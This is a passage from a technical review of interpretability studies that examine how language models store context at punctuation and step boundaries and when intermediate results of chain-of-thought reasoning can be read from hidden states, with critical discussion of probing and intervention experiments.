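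| Benchmark and model | Original | No punctuation | No articles | No stop words | Neither stop words nor punctuation | GPT-4o's deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 3.2 3B | 39.8 | 39.1 | 38.6 | 34.7 | 34.2 | 37.7 |
| MMLU, Mistral 7B | 42.3 | 41.1 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| MMLU, Llama 3 8B | 43.0 | 41.9 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 35.1 | 40.3 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.2 | 34.8 | 35.6 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 34.6 |
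| BABILong, Llama 3.2 3B | 42.0 | 37.7 | 38.6 | 33.4 | 32.2 | 38.7 |
| BABILong, Mistral 7B | 37.3 | 32.2 | 36.8 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 31.2 |
| BABILong, Llama 3 8B | 38.8 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 33.1 | 30.7 | 36.0 |
| BABILong, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.6 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 32.6 | 32.2 | 30.8 |

Removing punctuation lowered accuracy by about one point on MMLU and three to five points on BABILong. Razzhigaev and colleagues take this as evidence that punctuation tokens store context. But removing punctuation also makes a text harder to parse and unlike most of the model's training data, and both would lower accuracy even if punctuation tokens stored nothing.

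GPT-4o's deletions were meant to answer this objection, but they don't quite do so. On BABILong, they lowered Mistral's and Qwen's performance slightly more than removing every stop word and every punctuation mark did. That would be odd if GPT-4o deleted only what was safe to delete, which suggests that the editing itself did some damage. The results for articles also fit poorly with the storage account. Determiners were among the easiest tokens to reconstruct the context from, yet removing every "a", "an" and "the" made no real difference to Llama 3 8B on BABILong. A cleaner experiment would leave the text alone and change only the hidden states.

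### Is punctuation necessary or sufficient?

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, did this with three small models: GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. They first fine-tuned each one on RuleTaker, a set of logic puzzles of the form "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", which the models answered with true, false or unknown.

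They set the states at full stops and question marks to zero, one layer at a time. If accuracy collapsed, punctuation was necessary at that layer. They then set everything except the punctuation to zero. If accuracy held up, punctuation was sufficient. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers (layers 7 to 11, counting from 0), in only one of DeepSeek's 24 layers, and in none of Gemma's.

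The GPT-2 result is weaker than it sounds because the question mark is the last token of the prompt. A causal model normally produces its answer from the last position, so the relevant information has to be there by the upper layers, whichever token is in that position. When Chauhan and colleagues tested question marks and full stops separately in GPT-2, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in the last five layers. Full stops were necessary but not sufficient in layers 0 to 4.

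Leaving only the full stops intact did preserve accuracy at layer 7, which Chauhan and colleagues attribute to information moving from the full stops to the question mark. But the full stops in these prompts come before the question, so their states cannot contain it, and it is hard to see how the model could answer from them alone. The model may have learned regularities in the puzzles during fine-tuning. Zeroing also creates states that never occur in normal use. When the researchers zeroed the full stops at layer 4, accuracy was high if the question mark was among the few tokens left intact, and fell as they restored more of the others.

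Swapping states between prompts is a more natural test. For example, Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state at the first full stop, after "Dave is nice", with the one after "Ben is purple", then asked the model whether Ben was purple. In DeepSeek, the answer followed the swapped state just over 20% of the time at most layers, but about 60% of the time at layer 4. GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. In both models, swapping the states at the sentence's words but not at the full stop had a strong effect in the lowest layers, and most of that effect was gone by about layer 4. Relay should produce this pattern, because content moves from the words to the full stop. But in Gemma, swapping the full stop's state had almost no effect at any layer. The researchers suggest that Gemma's training by distillation or the models' different context lengths may be responsible, but this is guesswork because the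 three models also differ in many other ways.

### Attention without content

A punctuation mark may receive heavy attention because it is an attention sink, rather than because it holds a summary of earlier tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes sinks as tokens that attract extremely high attention although they carry little information. The best-known example is the marker that begins a text. The usual explanation, which *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) summarises, is that a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant. The head can then place most of the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds almost nothing to the head's output.

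In the pen example, adding a start-of-text token with a score of 6 and a value of zero reduces the weight on "12" from 0.70 to 0.05, because the new token's exponential is 403 and it takes 93% of the weight. The full stop then receives almost nothing from "12" and nothing from the start token, even though the start token looks the most important in a plot of the attention weights.

Punctuation marks can act as sinks too. In a sample of 1,000 sentences from the web, Ferrando and Voita found that attention and the MLPs in most layers of Llama 2 7B made no noticeable contribution to the state of the first full stop in a text. Later tokens attended to that full stop much as they did to the start-of-text marker. The same happened with the full stop in "St. Thomas", which doesn't end a sentence, so it is unlikely that the model was using the position to sum up a sentence.

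The measure may account for part of this. State vectors at sinks have very large norms, and Ferrando and Voita rate each contribution relative to the resulting sum, so any ordinary contribution to such a state will look tiny. But the model rescales a state before passing it to the next layer, so a small contribution would also be small in that layer's input. This behaviour occurs only at the first full stop of the whole text. In the pen problem, that full stop would usually be in the question, so those in the chain of thought would not be affected.

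Attention sinks can form within reasoning chains as well as at the start token. In *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fed 30 chains about competition mathematics to a range of models and looked for tokens whose states pointed in nearly the same direction as the start token's. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, they found 75 such tokens. These behaved like ordinary tokens up to layer 22, where an MLP turned them into sinks. Qwen3-14B had 7,662 sinks, or about 255 per chain. A fifth of these were line breaks and about a third were digits, so both a result and the boundary after it can contain sinks.

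The key and value vectors of these sinks are unusually short, so the sinks attract attention but pass on little information. If a boundary token turns into a sink at layer 22, a probe might read the step's content from it at layer 20 but find little more than a generic sink vector at layer 25. Wong and colleagues found no such sinks in Llama 3.1 8B, where only one token per chain behaved like a sink. Anyone who studies line breaks in Qwen3 should check for these sinks, since they alone may make results differ between the two model families.

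Attention sinks do not account for the results on sentiment, because Tigges and colleagues would have seen no effect from exchanging the values of a token that carried no content. Some tokens may act as sinks while others carry content, and this may vary by layer and model, but attention weights alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases. Attention can also depend on frequency, since punctuation in the translation model NLLB-200 attracted attention in proportion to how common it was in the training text.

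### Restricting later tokens to separators

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SepLLM*, began from attention weights of exactly this kind. In Llama 3 8B, separators such as commas, full stops and line breaks received more attention than content words while the model processed a maths problem. The researchers inferred that each separator holds a compressed version of the segment before it. They then tested this by closing off the direct route. Each token could attend only to the first few tokens of the text, to all earlier separators and to its $n$ nearest neighbours. For every other token, they set the score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero:

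$$s_{ij} = \begin{cases} q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d} & \text{if } j \text{ is an initial token, a separator or a neighbour} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A separator can still gather information from the tokens in its own segment because they are nearby. Once those tokens drop out of the window, later tokens can get information from them only through the separator or some other chain of visible positions.

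They first applied the restriction to Llama 3 8B Instruct without further training, on GSM8K, with $n = 256$. They compared this with making tokens at regular intervals visible instead of separators, and with using the same memory for a wider window of neighbours.

| Distant tokens that remain visible | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Share of the cache in use (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All (ordinary attention) | 77.8 | 100.0 |
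| Separators | 77.2 | 47.4 |
| Every fourth token | 72.7 | 49.1 |
| Every fifth token | 70.4 | 45.6 |
| None, but 380 neighbours | 70.9 | 47.5 |

Separators mattered more than other tokens. Accuracy also depended on which kinds of separator were kept in the cache. The model scored 76.7% with four kinds instead of the usual nine, and 70.7% with two, although the share of the cache in use differed by less than two percentage points. This is good evidence that the states at separators in an ordinary Llama 3 model contain something that later tokens can use.

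But this information was probably not the content of reasoning steps. The window of 256 neighbouring tokens is longer than a typical solution. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiments, the chains that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for the same benchmark averaged 179 tokens. So while writing step 2, the model could usually attend to every token of step 1. The text beyond the window was mostly the eight worked examples before the question, which may matter more for the format of an answer than for any particular number in it. A better test for reasoning would shrink the window to a few tokens and check whether the model can still use the 12.

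Chen and colleagues also hid a single fact in a long text and reported that the restricted model could usually retrieve it, even after the fact's tokens had left the cache. But in their Llama 3 8B version, the first two and last two layers kept full attention. The model could still read the fact directly in those four layers, so its success does not show that separators had stored the fact.

They also trained models with the restriction in place from the start. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 64 neighbours predicted the last word of passages from LAMBADA, a test that requires a long context, with 29.0% accuracy. It scored 26.7% when it could not attend to distant separators either, and 33.3% with ordinary attention. With 128 neighbours, the restricted model almost matched ordinary attention, scoring 33.2%. According to the paper, this training compels the model to condense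 each segment into its separator. The result shows that a transformer can learn to rely on boundary summaries when it has few alternatives, but not that it forms them when it can attend to every earlier token.

Adapting an existing model took little training. After 200 steps of fine-tuning under the restriction, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 77.6% on GSM8K, compared with 77.3% for the original model under the same strict marking. The base version needed 500 steps and scored 56.0%, compared with 54.4% for its original. These small gains may come from the extra training, since the ordinary-attention scores appear to be from the original models without fine-tuning. The small number of steps suggests that separators in Llama 3 already held much of the needed information, or at least that the model could easily learn to put it there.

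## When intermediate results can be read from hidden states

In the pen problem, the 12 could become readable from the hidden states while the model reads the question, at the equals sign just before the model writes the number, or only once the number is in the text. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) examined when such results become readable in nine open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters.

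### A probe for every position and layer

The problems are short strings of equations such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". Three worked examples show the model how to copy out both equations, solve the second one ("B=5"), repeat the first, substitute the result ("A=1+5") and give the answer ("A=6"). The letters and numbers vary, some problems use minus instead of plus, and every value is a single digit. Every model except the smallest had close to 100% accuracy at all five levels of difficulty.

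Kudo and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for every position $t$, layer $\ell$ and variable, with one weight vector $w_c$ per digit:

$$\hat{v} = \arg\max_{c \in \{0,\dots,9\}} \big(w_c^\top h_t^{\ell} + b_c\big)$$

Each probe had 10,000 training problems and 2,000 test problems. No equation appeared in both sets, because a probe that has met 2+3 with the label 5 could pass the test by recognizing the two operands. A value counted as readable from the first position at which the probe for some layer was more than 90% accurate:

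$$t^* = \min\{t : \max_{\ell}\, \mathrm{acc}(t, \ell) > 0.9\}$$

The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B on level 4, where the question includes an unnecessary equation. Each accuracy is the highest over all layers and positions.

| Variable | Calculations needed | Accuracy before the chain (%) | Accuracy within the chain (%) | Passes 90% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from "A=1+B" | 2 | 17.2 | 100 | "A=6" |
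| B, from "B=2+3" | 1 | 47.7 | 100 | "B=5" |
| C, from "C=4+5" | 1 (irrelevant) | 43.7 | 23.7 | never |

When the question stated a value, as in "B=2", the probes read it perfectly before the chain of thought. For every value that the model had to calculate and needed for its answer, probe accuracy passed 90% only during the chain. On level 3, which has no irrelevant equation, accuracy for B passed 90% at the token immediately before the written 5.

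The probe was almost certain to succeed at that token, because the model is about to write the 5 and computes its output scores from the top hidden state using something close to a linear probe. The low accuracy earlier on is more informative. For A on level 3, five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8% before the chain, which suggests that their probes had learned only to guess the most common digit. For B, the nine models ranged from 29% to 67%, which is too high for guessing but counts as a "no" under a 90% threshold. The states might hold the finished sum in half the problems or partial information in all of them, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two.

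Before the chain, C was almost as readable as B, and in Qwen2.5 32B it was slightly more so (64.4% against 62.8%). This counts against Kudo and colleagues' suggestion that the model may avoid calculating C because it is irrelevant. The readability of B and C diverged only within the chain, where the model writes B down and never mentions C. C's absence from the text explains this difference as well as its irrelevance does.

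In another test, Qwen2.5 7B had to give the answer at once, as "A=6". It got 77.8% of the problems right, and the probes peaked at 79.2% for B and 80.7% for A. The model never wrote B in this format, so some information about an unwritten sub-result can be read from its hidden states.

If the pen problem behaves like these equations, the grid of positions and layers should look roughly like this:

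| Position | 12 | 7 |
|---|---|---|
| End of the question | partly readable | close to guessing |
| "=" in step 1 | readable in the upper layers | not yet reliable |
| "12" | readable in every layer | not yet reliable |
| Full stop after "12" | readable if attention has copied it | not yet reliable |
| "=" in step 2 | perhaps still readable as a copy | readable in the upper layers |
| "7" | perhaps still readable as a copy | readable in every layer |

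The distinction between layers comes partly from the bare sums discussed earlier, where the correct result could be read only from deep layers. Where a digit is written out, its embedding already contains the value.

### Changing the states before and during the chain

Kudo and colleagues tested which states affect the output by dividing the grid into blocks, each covering one equation and four layers. They replaced the states in one block with states from a different problem and kept the original text up to a chosen token. They then checked whether the model produced the other problem's value at that token.

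Changing the chain strongly affected the final answer, while changing the question had little effect. The 5 in "B=5" depended on the chain's copy of "B=2+3". Changing the same equation in the question had almost no effect in most of the Qwen models and a weak effect in the other families. The 5 in "A=1+5" depended on the block "B=5" rather than the "B=2+3" before it, so the model seems to have reused the written result instead of adding 2 and 3 again. However, each block covers a whole equation, so the experiment does not show whether the number came from the digit or from a token after it.

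The format partly explains this reliance on recent text. The chain repeats each equation before solving it, so even a model that had computed B while reading the question would have little need to retrieve it from there. The interventions show which source the model used, but a state it did not use may still have contained the sum.

The first version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), instead concluded that models solved simple sub-problems before the chain (think-to-talk) and harder ones during it (talk-to-think). This conclusion drew on an intervention that replaced the states at two positions near the end of the question, from layer 12 upwards, with states from a problem in which the last number of "B=2+3" was different. When Qwen2.5 7B then wrote its own chain, its answer switched to that of the other problem in all 2,000 cases, but it never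 switched when the researchers forced the model to follow the original chain.

Judging by the position numbers, the two positions were the changed digit and the semicolon after it. The new states would then have carried the new digit into the model, which could copy it into the chain and add the numbers there. So the result does not show that the model had calculated B in advance, and the published version's conclusion is safer.

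Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, repeated the task with Qwen2.5 7B and tested directly whether the model carries B forward when it must answer immediately. Merin replaced the states at all five positions between the end of B's equation and the token before the answer, at every layer. If those positions stored B, the replacement would have led to an answer that was correct for neither problem in the pair. That answer appeared in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the states at one of the numbers in B's equation. The operands' tokens kept affecting the answer until about layer 23 of 28. In this setting, the model apparently returns to the original numbers late in the network and does not keep a finished B at the positions in between.

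In a small exception, replacing the same five positions produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of pairs with different answers, mostly through the equals sign just before the answer. Information that depends on B may therefore reach that sign before the model answers. For problems solved with a chain, Merin's tests could not determine whether the model represents B before the chain starts.

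### States at the ends of steps

Kudo and colleagues probed every token of artificial reasoning chains. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* probed only the hidden state at the end of each step, on three kinds of problem. In the first, the model gives the next closing bracket in a sequence such as "[{(", and the label is the number of brackets still open, from 0 to 10. In the second, PrOntoQA, the model applies rules about invented creatures ("every wumpus is a zumpus") to decide whether a statement is true. Every step in a chain has the same label, the truth value at the end of the chain. The third uses GSM8K word problems, and the label is whether the step adds, subtracts or multiplies.

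The paper uses a linear probe for each layer but reports only one accuracy for each model and task, so it does not show at what depth the information appears.

| Model | Open brackets (%) | Truth value (%) | Operation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 81.1 | 91.7 | 81.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9 | 91.8 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.0 | 91.7 | 74.2 |

These accuracies are respectable, but the text of the steps mostly contains the labels. A typical step in the bracket task reads "Seen '{', stack depth is 2", and the probe has to recover the 2 from a state at the end of that sentence. Similarly, a step such as "She has 15 × 2 = 30 eggs" contains the multiplication sign. The truth value is an exception because it appears later in the text. But all steps of a chain have the same truth value, so the accuracy for it means little if steps from one chain were in both the training and the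 test data. Three different models also reached almost the same accuracy, which hints that the probes rely on something in the texts themselves.

On the bracket task, a probe of Gemma 2 9B recovered the number of open brackets with 82% accuracy, although the model solved none of the problems. The paper calls this a "mapping gap", in which the model encodes the structure of the task but fails to use it. A simpler explanation is that the number of open brackets does not determine which one to close next. "[{" and "{[" both have two open brackets but need different closing brackets, so a model could track the number perfectly and still answer incorrectly.

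"Decay" in the title refers to the influence of steps on the answer, and has nothing to do with information fading from the hidden states. The paper corrupts one step, deletes all the steps after it, and measures the margin $m$ between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one. The loss of confidence is

$$\mathrm{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{|m_{\text{clean}}|}$$

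In the pen problem, one would change "3 × 4 = 12" to "3 × 4 = 14", delete step 2, and measure how far the margin for 7 falls. If it falls from 4 to 2, the loss is 50%. (The paper also divides both margins by a constant, which doesn't change the percentage.) The paper calls the step with the largest average loss the reasoning horizon. Decay is the decline in influence after that step.

The paper puts the horizon at 70% to 85% of the way through a chain. But for Llama and DeepSeek on PrOntoQA it was step 16 of 16, which leaves no later steps in which decay could appear. Deleting the later steps also makes the measure harder to interpret. The paper acknowledges that a small loss could mean either that the corrupted step was unimportant or that the earlier steps were already enough.

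### Reading the final answer early

The evidence on when final answers can be read is less consistent than the evidence on sub-results. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained linear probes on the last token before the chain of thought and predicted the model's final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most of their tasks. Kudo and colleagues, discussing earlier work by Cox, point out that a model can answer many such questions from general knowledge without reasoning. The early probe performed poorly on a logical deduction task, where the model does need to reason.

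A small exploratory experiment from 2025 applied linear probes to the hidden states of single tokens in Gemma 3 27B's reasoning on 500 two-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. The reasoning chains averaged 260 tokens. The probes stayed close to chance until the last 40 tokens and matched the model's own accuracy only in the last 10. With 500 questions and about 5,000 numbers in each hidden state, a probe could easily miss a weak signal.

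The type of probe may matter just as much. In *reasoning theater*, a study by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, single-token linear probes identified the final answer to MMLU questions with at most 31.85% accuracy, when guessing gives about 25%. Probes that used attention to combine the states of many tokens reached 87.98%, averaged over all positions in the chain. An answer can therefore be readable from the chain so far even when it is hard to read from any one token, so a failed probe at the end of a step should not be treated as evidence that the model has not yet settled on an answer.

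### Is the readable value just a copy?

At the full stop after step 1, a probe might only be reading a copy of the written 12. The model might use that copy when processing later tokens, but the probe's success would not show that the model calculated the number at that position or that the position has a special role in storing results.

The same problem arises before the model has written the result, because a probe can do arithmetic on copied operands. Suppose that a state holds separate directions for two numbers $a$ and $b$ and nothing about their sum. A linear probe can give each possible answer $c$ the score

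$$s_c = 2ca + 2cb - c^2 = (a+b)^2 - (a+b-c)^2$$

Each term depends on at most one of the two numbers, so the probe can compute it from the copies alone. The score is highest when $c = a + b$. For example, if the numbers are 2 and 3, the answers 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. The same method works for products if logarithms replace the numbers, so a linear probe could read 12 from a state that contains only the 3 and the 4. The method is no longer exact when some problems add and others subtract, as in Kudo and colleagues' task, though a probe might still be partly accurate.

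Merin's experiments suggest that copies of this kind are widespread. Merin made ten versions of each word problem, differing only in the last digit of one number. After Merin subtracted the average state of the ten versions, a probe at the last token of the prompt identified the digit with average accuracies between 79% and 88% in three of the four models tested, and higher in the fourth. Digits in irrelevant sentences left similar traces, and so did a colour word. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, identified the digit only 12% to 27% of the time, when chance is 10%, so a standard probe can largely miss a digit that is present.

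The ordinary probe becomes less accurate with distance from the digit. In Ouro 1.4B, a model that runs the same layers up to four times, the probe read a copied digit perfectly at the digit's own token, about half the time one token later (and only early in the computation), and at chance from three tokens on. The full stop in the pen problem comes directly after the 12, so the probe could read a copy of the number there. A step with several words between its result and the full stop would be a harder test.

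Merin then measured how much of the apparent calculation in Kudo and colleagues' task came from copying. The model wrote a shortened chain, "B=5, A=6". Replacing the whole state at the end of B's equation in the question changed the value the model wrote for B in 96% of pairs. Replacing only the part of the state that encoded the copied digit also changed it in 96% of pairs. Replacing the part that encoded B, while leaving the copied digit alone, changed it in only 2%. A probe for B would have done reasonably well at this position, but nearly all of the state's influence came from the copied digit, which was one of the operands.

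### Designs that exclude copying

One solution is to compare the probe's accuracy with what copies of the input digits alone would allow. Merin gives the same type of probe a list of the input digits, each in its own slot, and calls its accuracy the copy ceiling. Accuracy on the real hidden states exceeds this ceiling by 0.38 at the end of B's equation and by 0.14 at the last token before the chain. The model had therefore combined the operands in some way, but not necessarily by adding them, since a random mixture of two digits can also make their sum readable.

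Merin tested whether the hidden states contain the result by using pairs of problems that differed only in whether they added or subtracted. If the states contain the result, they should vary with $a+b$ in the addition problems and with $a-b$ in the subtraction problems. In Kudo and colleagues' task, they varied more with $a-b$ than with $a+b$ in both. This doesn't prove that the result was absent, because Merin saw the same pattern three tokens before the model wrote a result.

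Other experiments study intermediate results that never appear in the text. Merin had Qwen2.5 7B complete sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which require the model to identify the country without writing it. From layer 12 on, a simple classifier could identify the country from the hidden state at the last token with 92% to 100% accuracy. The model must have worked the country out, since it had no written answer to copy, but it did not use the country from that token. Replacing the hidden state there with one for a different country had no effect on the answer up to layer 20, whereas making the same replacement at the city's name usually changed the answer to the different country's capital.

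Intermediate results can also be read from models trained to reason without writing out their steps. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined a model that passes six hidden vectors forward in place of written reasoning. In a chain of calculations modulo 50, the intermediate result was readable across all six. In *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, Yu (2024) found that intermediate results were readable in models trained to skip the written steps, but hardly at all in models only told to skip them.

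Even when a model doesn't write down an intermediate value, a probe may still be able to calculate it from other numbers in the hidden states. In one of Merin's tests, Ouro solved problems of the form $a + b - c$ without writing $a + b$, and the states just before the last digit of the answer contained a faint trace of that sum. But the sum also equals the answer plus $c$, so the probe may have calculated it that way. Similarly, if the model had to answer the pen problem at once, a probe might find 12 by adding 5 to the 7 the model was about to write.

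A third way, and the only one that suits ordinary written chains, is to probe chains that contain errors. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan extended their work on bare sums to structured chains of thought, and could still read both the digit the model produced and the correct digit, though they read the correct one slightly less accurately than in bare sums. When the two differ, the correct digit can't be a copy of the model's result. In the faulty pen chain, this would mean finding 12 at a full stop that follows "14". The probe might still have worked out the 12 from copies of the 3 and the 4, so the copy ceiling for such a test should include the operands as well as the written result. In a correct chain, the written 12 already puts that ceiling at 100%, so no probe at the full stop can exceed it.

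## Whether a boundary state describes the finished step or the next one

After writing "Step 1: 3 × 4 = 12.", the model starts a new line. The hidden state at that line break could hold four kinds of information:

- the result just obtained, 12
- the step's number in the chain, 1
- the kind of operation, multiplication
- the coming text, "Step 2: 12 − 5 = 7"

A single boundary state can encode the result, number and operation of the finished step, along with the coming text of the next step. These kinds of information overlap. For example, if the finished step is number 1, the next marker can be predicted to contain a 2.

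### Why training favours the coming text

Training adjusts a model's weights so that each token of the training text becomes more probable given the tokens before it. For a text of $N$ tokens, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \log p(x_{i+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_i)$$

The states at position $i$ affect this sum in two ways. The top state produces the prediction for $x_{i+1}$, and the states below it supply keys and values to later positions, which affects the later terms. No term measures how well a state describes the text already written. A copy of the 12 at the line break lowers the loss only if it helps to predict some later token, and the model can also get the 12 at later positions by attending to the written digits.

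The format of the steps also affects what the state at a line break represents. If the steps are numbered, the token after the line break is "Step", and predicting it requires no information about the pens in the problem. If the model writes freely, the next word might be "Subtracting", and the state at the line break then has to reflect what the next step does.

A state may still predict tokens further ahead, and *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) offers two explanations. Under "pre-caching", the model computes information for later positions even though it doesn't help predict the next token. Under "breadcrumbs", the information that helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. If the state before "Step" contained the coming subtraction, that would be pre-caching, because the subtraction doesn't help predict "Step". If the state before "Subtracting"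 contained the subtraction because it helped predict that word, and a probe could also use it to predict the 5, that would be an example of breadcrumbs. The study found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2 and more in larger ones.

More recent evidence also favours the breadcrumbs explanation. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions ahead from Gemma 2's states. The features most attributable to pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than the features directly useful for predicting the next token. So if a probe at a boundary predicts the coming text, the model has not necessarily prepared that text in advance.

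### Reading the step number

Sun and colleagues studied boundary states in three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and a "distilled" model further trained on reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1. They prompted each model to number its steps and put a marker such as "####" before its final answer. For each layer and step number, they trained a linear probe to identify the states just before that step's marker.

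The state before "Step 1" was identifiable with over 99% accuracy at every layer in all three models, and the state before "Step 2" reached that level by layer 2. Accuracy rose more slowly across layers for later steps. For "Step 5", accuracy at layer 0 ranged from 58% in the base model to 77% in the distilled model, and it passed 90% only after layer 6.

Step numbers were already separable in the base model, before reasoning training. In the distilled model, steps 3 to 5 were slightly harder to separate, but the state before the answer marker could be distinguished with over 99% accuracy at layer 0, compared with 93% in the base model and 80% in the instruction-tuned one. Sun and colleagues conclude that reasoning training mainly makes the state before the answer recognizable at earlier layers.

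Probes trained on one version also worked on the others, with accuracy above 90% at the best layer for nearly all pairs. Averaged over all layers, accuracy exceeds 90% in only 17 of 36 combinations in the paper's figures, and in only two of 18 for steps 3 to 5, although the paper says most of these averages exceed 90%.

The probes also transferred to other tasks. The table shows the best accuracy over all layers for probes trained on GSM8K chains with numbered steps. In the last column, the model had no required format.

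| State before | MATH-500 | MMLU | GSM8K, free format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Step 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Step 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Step 4 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Step 5 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Answer marker | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

### Content, position or format?

Some of these results are less interesting than they look. The state before "Step 1" comes before any reasoning, and in most chains it is presumably the end of the prompt, which is the same for every problem, so any probe should recognize it. At the state before the answer marker, the model has to predict "####" instead of "Step", so a probe that identifies this state does much the same job as the model's output layer. High accuracy at the very bottom of the network also suggests that a probe recognizes the token or its immediate surroundings. The distilled model may simply end its last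 step with a different token.

The remaining states come before steps 2 to 5. Two tokens after each one, the model must write the next step's number, which it can get by using attention to copy the number from the previous marker and adding one. Being able to separate these states by step number therefore shows that the model tracks the number, but not that the state contains anything the finished step established, since the probe would predict the same number after "3 × 4 = 12" and "3 × 4 = 14".

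Sun and colleagues argue that the states capture accumulated computation rather than formatting, and their best evidence is the free-format test. Even on chains without "Step" markers, the best layer reached at least 84% accuracy for every step. But some of those chains were numbered lists, and in any format a later step comes after more text. When the researchers shuffled the step labels as a control, accuracy fell to 59%. This shows that the probes can't learn arbitrary labels, but it doesn't rule out that they rely on position in the text. Testing that would require a predictor given only the number of tokens the model has written so far.

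A general signal of progress through the chain could also explain the transfer. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that linear probes can estimate from a single state what fraction of the chain is complete, though less reliably in long chains. A probe for step numbers could use the same signal.

He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, object to comparing chains by step number at all, because step 2 may set up the problem in one solution and do the main calculation in another. They convert step $j$ of a chain with $L$ steps into one of $K$ phases:

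$$b = 1 + \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{(j-1)(K-1)}{\max(L-1,\,1)}\right)$$

With five phases, step 2 belongs to phase 3 in a three-step chain and to phase 2 in a five-step chain. Grouping states by step number produced a clear cluster only for the first step, and the match between clusters and labels was 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grouping by phase within a single question raised the match to 0.53.

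Part of that improvement may come from looking at one question at a time, which removes the differences between questions. The low figure for step numbers doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues either. States cluster by a property when it dominates the differences between them, but a linear probe needs only one direction that reflects the property, even if the property accounts for little of the total variation. Both results are consistent with a state that encodes the step number in a small part and mostly encodes other things.

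*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) gives a more general reason for caution. It found that states fell into neat groups by type of reasoning, but concluded that the groups reflected the format of the tasks. The type predicted for a reasoning chain matched the intended type only 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. Pushing states from one group towards another had no more effect than random pushes of the same size.

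### Late steps, correctness and steering

Sun and colleagues also measured how far the final-layer state moves from one boundary to the next. The distance between the first two boundaries was almost identical in chains that ended in correct answers (170.1) and incorrect ones (169.8). The distance between the last step and the answer marker was 115.0 in correct chains and 101.6 in incorrect ones.

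They then trained classifiers to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Features from the first two steps gave an average AUROC of about 0.63. Combining the state before the answer marker with the movement in the last step gave 0.83 on average across layers and 0.87 at the best layer. A classifier given only the number of steps scored 0.65, and one given the model's next-token probabilities at the boundaries scored 0.77. When they balanced the chains by length, the late-step classifier still scored 0.85.

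They take this as a sign that correctness depends on how a model reaches its final state as well as on the state itself, but their own repeated runs don't support this. Averaged over three random seeds, the best classifier using only the state before the answer marker scored 0.859, and the best one that also used the movement scored 0.853. The last step has also usually stated the answer before the model writes the answer marker, so in the pen problem, the classifier would see a state that comes after "12 − 5 = 7".

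The classifier also transferred much worse than the step-number probes, falling to 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on MMLU and 0.60 on free-format GSM8K. Its predictions may partly reflect question difficulty, since He and colleagues found that early correctness signals mostly disappear in comparisons between chains for the same question.

Sun and colleagues next tried to use the warnings. Inserting "Wait, let me double check" before every answer lowered accuracy by 30.5 percentage points. Inserting text only when the classifier predicted a mistake, which happened on 12% of problems, generally lowered accuracy far less, and prompting for another step now raised it by 0.9 points. That prompt corrected 26 of the 90 wrong answers that the classifier had flagged but changed 14 correct ones to wrong ones.

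In another intervention, they averaged the states of correct chains at each step to get an "ideal" path. Whenever a new chain strayed too far from this path, they pushed its state back towards the average. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on the 171 problems with six steps (13 more correct answers) and from 67.7% to 75.4% on the 65 problems with seven (five more), but hardly changed on shorter ones. These numbers are encouraging but small, and the researchers don't report what random pushes of the same size would do.

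Their control over chain length is more informative about what the boundary states contain. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the state before the answer marker and the states before the step markers:

$$s^{\ell} = \mathrm{mean}_k\big(h^{\ell}_{\text{before answer}} - h^{\ell}_{\text{before step } k}\big)$$

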